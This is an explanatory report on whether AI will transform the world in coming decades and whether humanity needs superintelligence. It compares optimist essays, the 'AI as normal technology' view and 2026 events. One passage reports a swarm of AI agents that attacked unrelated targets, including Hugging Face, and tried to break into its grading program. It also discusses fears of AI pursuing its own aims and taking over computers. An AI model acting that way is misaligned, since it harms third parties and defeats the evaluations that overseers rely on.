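# Will AI transform the world in the coming decades, and does humanity need a superintelligence to have a good future?

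## What "transformative" and "superintelligent" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do mental work, such as translating, diagnosing, programming or proving theorems. Since the early 2020s most attention has gone to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. More than a billion people now use AI, and some leaders of AI companies expect far more capable systems within a few years.

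This report addresses two questions. The first is factual, and concerns how large AI's effects will be over the coming decades and how fast they will come. The second is about ends and means, and concerns whether a good future for humanity depends on building a machine far more capable than any human. People who expect AI to transform the world often treat the second question as settled too, partly because the main terms in the debate sound interchangeable but have different meanings.

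### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" gained its present meaning at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Farming turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilisations, and industrialisation began the sustained economic growth that continues today. Open Philanthropy later published a short note to stress how large a change it meant, because businesses and journalists call far smaller things transformative.

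Karnofsky thought the comparison left too much to judgment and added a more concrete test, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems could perform every function of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
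- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver.

None of these requires a machine with a human-like mind, or one that beats people at everything. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up research enormously even if it were useless at most other jobs. AI could therefore transform the world without being superintelligent, so the two opening questions are separate.

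Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) set a lower bar in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that every kind of transformation involves "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it has. Transformations differ in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how much they change them). AI is "narrowly transformative" if it irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It is "transformative" if it changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. It is "radically transformative" if it also shifts measures of human progress, such as health and economic output, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

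Karnofsky's definition matches only the radical grade on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity therefore expects transformative AI by their definition but not by Karnofsky's, and two people who agree on every prediction can still disagree about whether to call AI transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that historians have not agreed that any single technology, even steam power, produced a radical transformation alone. Clusters of inventions seem to have done it together. They add that AI may be an unusual case because it is less a single invention than a method that yields many.

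### General-purpose technologies and diffusion

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, following the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, define a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and ends up in wide use, with many applications and many spillovers into other fields. Electricity is the standard example, and the steam engine and the computer also qualify. Nuclear weapons don't qualify, despite their effect on international politics, because they have so few uses.

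Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use, including the changes in work and institutions that this requires. It can take decades. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power, according to research that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They distinguish three points in time: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when people use it in ordinary products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

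AI may spread faster than electricity did, since software needs no new wiring. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment.

### From general intelligence to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. An example would be a single system that could take over from an accountant on Monday and a translator on Tuesday with no more preparation than a competent new employee needs. Definitions vary, though, and the differences have large consequences. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Other researchers compare AI with the best human professionals, or score it on the abilities that psychologists test in people. Sarma and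 colleagues cite one such scoring, which put GPT-4 27 percent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 57 percent, with glaring weaknesses in long-term memory.

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap reflects the difference between being able to do a job and replacing the people who do it, but Sarma and colleagues attribute much of it to how the survey framed its questions.

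Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Karnofsky quotes. Chess programs have for years beaten every human player by a margin no amount of practice could close, but they are not superintelligent because they can do this only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar margin in law, chemistry, military planning, persuasion and the design of AI systems.

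This last ability explains why many people expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train models. Its developers could use the savings to train a stronger model, which might then find an improvement that the first would have missed. Weak forms of the loop already exist, since AI writes code and produces training data for later models. An intelligence explosion is the strong form, in which the loop keeps accelerating without outside input. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of crossing the self-improvement threshold by 2028 at 60 percent. Evidence that AI speeds up some AI research does not by itself show that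 the loop will keep accelerating.

### Five separate claims

Public argument tends to treat belief in superintelligence as a package. It contains at least five claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible. Nothing in physics or in the nature of thought rules it out.
2. It is near, a matter of years or perhaps a couple of decades.
3. Once it exists, it will change the world quickly, without the long wait that followed electrification.
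4. It would be good for humanity on the whole.
5. It is needed: without it, humanity cannot have a good future.

These claims are largely independent. Superintelligence must be possible if it is near, but someone could think it is centuries away and still expect it to transform the world within a year of its arrival. The first three claims are about facts, while the claim that superintelligence would be good combines a prediction about how it would behave and who would control it with a judgment about what is worth having.

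People hold these claims in different combinations. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sees no human ability that machines could not in principle reproduce, and agrees with those who expect superintelligence soon about the direction of events. But Williams doubts the speed and scale they predict, and expects slower self-improvement, more uneven superintelligence, and more gradual effects on society. Williams therefore accepts that superintelligence is possible but doubts that it is near or that it would transform society quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", also expect its effects to be large but slow to arrive.

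The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks superintelligence is possible and near, but would probably be a disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads recent evidence as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, a timeline the most enthusiastic engineers would mostly agree with. He thinks the result would quite possibly kill everyone, but adds that governments or the companies themselves could still stop development.

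The claim that superintelligence is needed differs most from the others because it compares a future with superintelligence to one without it. A doctor might believe that a superintelligence would cure Alzheimer's disease, and that human researchers with more modest AI tools would cure it some years later. On this view, superintelligence would be good but not needed, though the earlier cure would matter greatly to patients who would otherwise die waiting. To show that superintelligence is needed, one would have to show what humanity cannot achieve without it. A new feat by an AI system is evidence about what is possible and how soon. It provides little evidence about whether superintelligence is needed, though it may suggest how much less capable systems can already do.

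### What AI can do in late 2026

AI systems can do a great deal, and this is clearest in mathematics because a proof is either right or wrong. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as Quanta Magazine recounts in *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Much bigger results followed within months.

On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smoothly driven fluid can, in the idealised mathematics, develop a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents, each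 working on its own and exchanging messages with the others, found the proof in 88 hours at a computing cost of several million dollars. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

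On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company's model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly on a single prompt, and had used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. By one ranking Mowshowitz cites, the manuscripts dealt with 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. One result slightly lowered the number of steps needed to multiply very large whole numbers, past a barrier that very few people had expected anyone to break, though the method is not practical.

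On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint, 2026, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, too many to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify it the next day without reading it all. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe how they confirmed that the code proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and how several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

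Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving any Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI helped solve two of the problems before the end of 2026.

Progress in software is harder to measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tracks what it calls the time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March. The plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. The model's predecessor, two and a half months older, had a time horizon of about five hours. Williams cites METR figures showing that time horizons have doubled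 every three to four months since 2024.

A model with a long time horizon on test problems is not necessarily dependable in real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. METR has begun to test for judgment. In its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America notes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Today's systems are superhuman at some tasks and mediocre at others, so they don't fit any of the definitions above neatly.

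Despite these proofs, AI has so far had little visible effect on the main American economic figures. Thompson, writing in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, found economic growth about average and unemployment below 5 percent. Radiologists' numbers and wages were still rising, although their work had looked like an early candidate for automation. The largest mathematical results came later, but capable AI had already been in wide use for years. Whether AI will transform the world in the coming decades depends on why its effect has been so small and whether that will last.

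## The hope that superintelligence will solve humanity's problems

People who place their hopes in superintelligence give little weight to today's economic figures, because they expect the largest benefits to come from systems that do not exist yet. Their central idea is much older than language models. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966), who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

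### From the last invention to the gentle singularity

Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is essentially what people now call a superintelligence. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

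Good added that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition people often leave out when they quote the line. He thought that even docile machines would cause overpopulation by curing disease and unemployment by replacing workers. He also thought they could make useful political and economic suggestions, which would be needed to deal with these problems. Good later lost his optimism. In an autobiographical note from 1998, described in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should read "extinction", because competition between countries would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

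The inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Extrapolating from the exponential growth of computing power, he predicted that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029. He thought that by 2045 machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence by so much that life would change beyond recognition, and he called this moment the singularity. Unlike Good, who had imagined a machine separate from its makers, Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines through tiny devices in the blood and brain, and to escape ageing and most disease by the same means. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), by which time some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI before 2029.

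Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, bases his optimism on the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, which improved predictably as developers gave it more computing power and data. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would mean the early 2030s if "a few" is three. He expected people to have personal teams of AI experts and children to have AI tutors in every subject. He thought humanity would eventually fix the climate, settle space and discover all of physics.

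In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that the takeoff had started. He predicted systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 confirmed the first prediction. He calls the change gentle because people quickly get used to each advance, and because he thinks that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes. He argues that shortages of intelligence and energy have long limited human progress, and that with plenty of both, and good government, people could in theory have anything else.

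Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, makes the bluntest case. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argues that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that earlier technology caused, and he describes AI as a universal problem solver. He thinks AI could end deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, among other causes. He therefore argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths it could have prevented, and that allowing those deaths is a form of murder. But Andreessen does not ask for a superintelligence. He writes about people and machines working together, and he expects much of the progress to come from free markets and abundant energy.

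### The compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, gives the most detailed version of this hope in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does, spend days or weeks on a task without supervision, and direct laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy would outdo the best human experts, though not necessarily by the wide margin that "superintelligence" implies. Together, the copies would have a much larger advantage.

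Dario Amodei's main forecast is that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years would begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

The argument for this tenfold acceleration starts from the observation that a few discoveries drive most of biology. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and therapies that reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He then asks whether such discoveries come slowly for lack of talent or for some other reason, and gives three grounds for thinking it is talent:

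- The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill and not luck.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
- Successful projects often began as poorly funded afterthoughts, so money does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

Most of these discoveries are also independent, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. Amodei limits his estimate to a factor of ten because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of a century's progress in one year.

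Clinical trials seem likely to slow progress, since testing a drug on people often takes years. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect small benefits. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the effect was so clear. He thinks about a year per drug would be enough if AI produced treatments that worked as well as those vaccines.

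From this he concludes that 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, medicine might prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most genetic diseases and most mental illness, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and reduce both cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95 percent or more. He also expects human lifespan to double to about 150 years, although nobody could confirm this within a decade.

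Amodei admits that the list rests on no rigorous method, and some items go further than his own benchmark supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace they would fall by about 87 percent in a century, and a 95 percent fall would take nearly 150 years. For lifespan, he notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. But most of the earlier gain, as he acknowledges, came from preventing deaths in childhood, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone can slow ageing.

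He is less confident about poverty. Average income is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and corruption and weak institutions are harder to overcome with intelligence than a virus is. Still, he thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. For comparison, several East Asian economies grew about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century.

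Amodei writes that growth of 20 percent a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 per person becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, while China's income per person was about $13,000 in 2024. Even in this dream scenario, catching up would therefore take the whole decade, and somewhat longer allowing for population growth.

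He makes no similar forecast about peace. He sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy, and some reason to fear the opposite, since it would improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, deny its rivals advanced chips, and share the benefits with countries that support it. This might make democracy secure around the world, but people would have to achieve this through politics.

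### Four premises

These writers share an argument, though none of them sets it out formally. It has four premises:

1. Developers can build a superintelligence, or something close to one, soon.
2. It would be vastly more capable than people.
3. Humanity's main problems, such as disease, poverty and war, yield to more intelligence.
4. No other way of solving them is as good or as fast.

If all four premises are true, humanity has a strong reason to build a superintelligence without delay. The writers rely on them to very different degrees.

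Kurzweil and Altman rely most heavily on the claim that superintelligence can come soon, and both assume that trends will continue. Such predictions have failed before. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Amodei mostly sets aside the question of timing and asks what would follow if powerful AI arrived. Andreessen's argument doesn't depend on a date, because he thinks any AI progress is worth having.

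Good argued that machines would become vastly capable by designing better machines. Amodei expects this kind of self-improvement to happen but to matter less than one might imagine, and his forecast depends more on the number and speed of copies of the AI. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, because it would still have to wait for experiments, data and people, among other limits. He also dislikes it when AI company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms. Outside critics have made the same complaint about this whole genre of writing.

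Andreessen is the most confident that intelligence can solve humanity's main problems, at least the material ones. Altman is nearly as confident but thinks good government is also required. Amodei has high confidence about disease, moderate confidence about poverty and low confidence about peace. Someone can accept everything in *Machines of Loving Grace* and still believe that the worst dangers people pose to one another will remain after AI has produced the advances it describes.

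Whether humanity needs a superintelligence depends most on the premise that nothing else would do as well, but proponents argue for this premise the least. Good asserted it in his opening sentence, where he wrote that human survival depends on the machine. Altman's essays hardly compare the future he describes with one that has only more modest AI. Andreessen defends technology in general, so his reasoning would support many specialised medical tools as much as one superintelligence.

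Amodei comes closest to testing whether humanity needs superintelligence for a good future. His "compressed century" is the progress that human scientists would make anyway, only sooner. He thinks unaided human research would eliminate most cancer during this century and would cure or prevent most mental illness within the next hundred years. He even describes AI as a faster way to reach a destination humanity was already heading towards. This supports the claim that powerful AI would speed up progress, but counts against the claim that a good future is impossible without it.

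Speed still matters a great deal to people who are ill now. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how many years of life people lose to such delays.

Beyond the four premises, the argument also requires that the machine do what people want and that the people in charge of it want something good. Good covered the first of these with his condition that the machine be docile. Altman plans first to solve the problem of getting AI to act on people's long-term wishes, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the risks were the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. During 2026, these requirements came to dominate the public statements of the people building AI.

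### The builders ask to slow down

In January, Amodei (2026) turned to the dangers of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that it might be one or two years away and that it was unclear whether human institutions were mature enough to handle it. He was concerned about AI systems that pursue their own aims, terrorists and dictators who might use AI to kill or seize power, and mass unemployment. But he considered it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, because other companies and authoritarian countries would continue developing it. He thought development could be slowed slightly at most, and only if democracies first used chip export controls to gain a few years' lead.

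Eight months later, on September 12, Amodei (2026) went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had tried to break into the program that was grading its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet.

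His plan had three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

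He did not support a pause in 2023, when many researchers signed an open letter asking for one, because he thought researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that time. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

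Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's call, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI had already paused the training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

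Governments were less willing to support a slowdown. According to the AI writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to protect an American monopoly. However, the White House later recommended steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators.

In the September essay, Amodei still thought AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring a renaissance of democracy. On November 30, Amodei (2026) described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He reasoned that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe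 otherwise.

Amodei's position now differs sharply from Andreessen's. Anyone who expects AI to cure most major diseases must accept that many people would die because of a delay of a year or two, and Amodei is willing to accept such a delay to lower the risk of catastrophe. The steps Anthropic has taken on its own are much smaller. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Six weeks is less than half the time AI's time horizons have recently taken to double. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

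In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the good outcome without arguing for it. Amodei's strategy assumes that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He adds that a company that races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example also draws its rivals into the race. Amodei partly agrees, saying that a company's lead gives it more influence over how carefully others work but also speeds up the whole field.

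## The view that AI is a normal technology with slow effects

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, but both expect it to change the world soon after it arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think even very capable AI would take decades to change the world. They set out this view in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which has become the best-known alternative to forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

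By "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI will spread gradually, that institutions will shape its effects, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said AI might transform society on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions. A change as large as the industrial revolution would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Narayanan therefore differs from Amodei mainly over how quickly the change will come and whether people will stay in charge of it.

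### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The argument starts from the long chain of events between a new AI capability and its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that AI helps or harms people only once someone deploys it. They divide the chain into four stages. Narayanan, in a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gave each stage an example, a way to measure it and the obstacles that slow it down:

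| Stage | What happens | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the last steps from model to product |
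| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Organisations and societies change | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Company structures, laws and norms |

The speed of invention matters least to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if AI research sped up without limit, because the other three stages would still take time. Invention could also be slow. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades because other ideas were in fashion, and something similar could happen again.

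Products have to be reliable as well as clever. In 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, now called *AI as Normal Technology*, gave the example of an AI agent that books flights. The agent might call a language model dozens of times, with a 2 percent chance of an error each time. If it made 50 calls and the errors were independent, only about 36 percent of bookings would go through without a mistake.

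Early adoption can look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users tried one on any given day. People are even slower to rely on AI where mistakes can kill. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

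Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict because it often requires many people to act together. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though failing to modernise it has been very expensive.

Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let the cars practise in difficult traffic until they had mastered easier conditions.

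### The electric factory

The main historical evidence for slow diffusion comes from the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David (1990) wrote that in 1900 electric dynamos were visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth in Britain and the United States had slowed while factories were beginning to electrify.

Devine (1983) traced American manufacturing's shift from steam to electric power. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the power for driving machinery. Electric motors had overtaken them by 1920 and supplied 78 percent by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

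Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories on a single floor, arranged the machines to suit the flow of materials, and gave each worker a small motor. According to History News Network, workers then made more decisions for themselves, so they needed more training and different contracts. American manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, four decades after electricity first went on sale.

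Steam power, too, raised productivity only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's improved engine went on sale, according to research by Nicholas Crafts that the International Monetary Fund (2025) summarises. One reason for the delay was that steam-powered industries at first made up only a small part of the economy.

If AI followed electricity's timetable from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the large productivity gains would arrive in the early 2060s. The analogy gives good reason to expect a delay, but it can't show how long the delay will be. Electricity's gains took so long partly because they required new buildings and power grids. A law firm that adopts AI needs neither, but it does need new procedures and someone to take responsibility for the AI's mistakes.

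### High scores and useful work

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, show how useful it is. AI can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure what people think it measures.

In the interview with Mounk, Narayanan divides most mental work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, each about a third of the job. AI now writes most code, which is the middle part of a software engineer's work. People still choose which problems to solve, check the results and take responsibility for them. If AI did the middle third instantly and nothing else changed, a project would still take two thirds as long as before. Narayanan says the other two parts have actually expanded to fill the time saved,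 and companies have kept their engineers. Economists use similar reasoning in models of "weak links", which are tasks that limit total output however much the others improve.

Mounk asked why AI could not take over the other two parts within three, five or ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around it. Narayanan agreed that this question was central to his disagreement with others, including critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation.

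*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, compares Narayanan and Kapoor's views with those behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both sides thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They disagreed about what the high scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

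Both sides, including the people who expect superintelligence soon, also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the statement appeared. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, but the forecast was still too cautious.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is far off, and in their original essay they also call the idea incoherent as people usually describe it. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions, so a mouse, a person and a machine can't be placed on a single scale. What matters to society, in their view, is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have become vastly more powerful over the centuries by improving their tools and knowledge, without comparable change in their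 brains. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, not with people working without it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The Mistake of Conflating Intelligence and Power*. He writes that if intelligence were simply the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

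Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far surpass people when the outcome depends on raw computation, as in chess, but they think few real tasks are like that. To test this, they predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. They also predicted that it will not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that chance plays such a large part in these areas that skilled people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

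The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It compares the argument about dimensions to claiming that no machine can be larger than a person because size also has many dimensions, even though a jumbo jet is obviously larger. The group also sees no reason why forecasting ability should stop at the human level, especially as people have repeatedly found ways to forecast better since the 1980s.

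*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team, so the AI can never come out ahead. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, the person no longer added anything. The essay describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. However, the forecasting prediction would fail only if AI did clearly better than the best human teams.

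The distinction between capability and power is still useful, because a highly capable AI with no money, equipment or permission to act can't do much. But this limit protects people only while they withhold those things, and companies have strong commercial reasons to provide them.

The chess example also suggests that a better test of whether AI is still just a tool is how much the person contributes to a human-AI team. In mathematics that contribution is shrinking quickly, as Alpöge found with the Riemann proof. Mathematics now looks more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, though this may not be true of law or medicine.

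### Control and resilience

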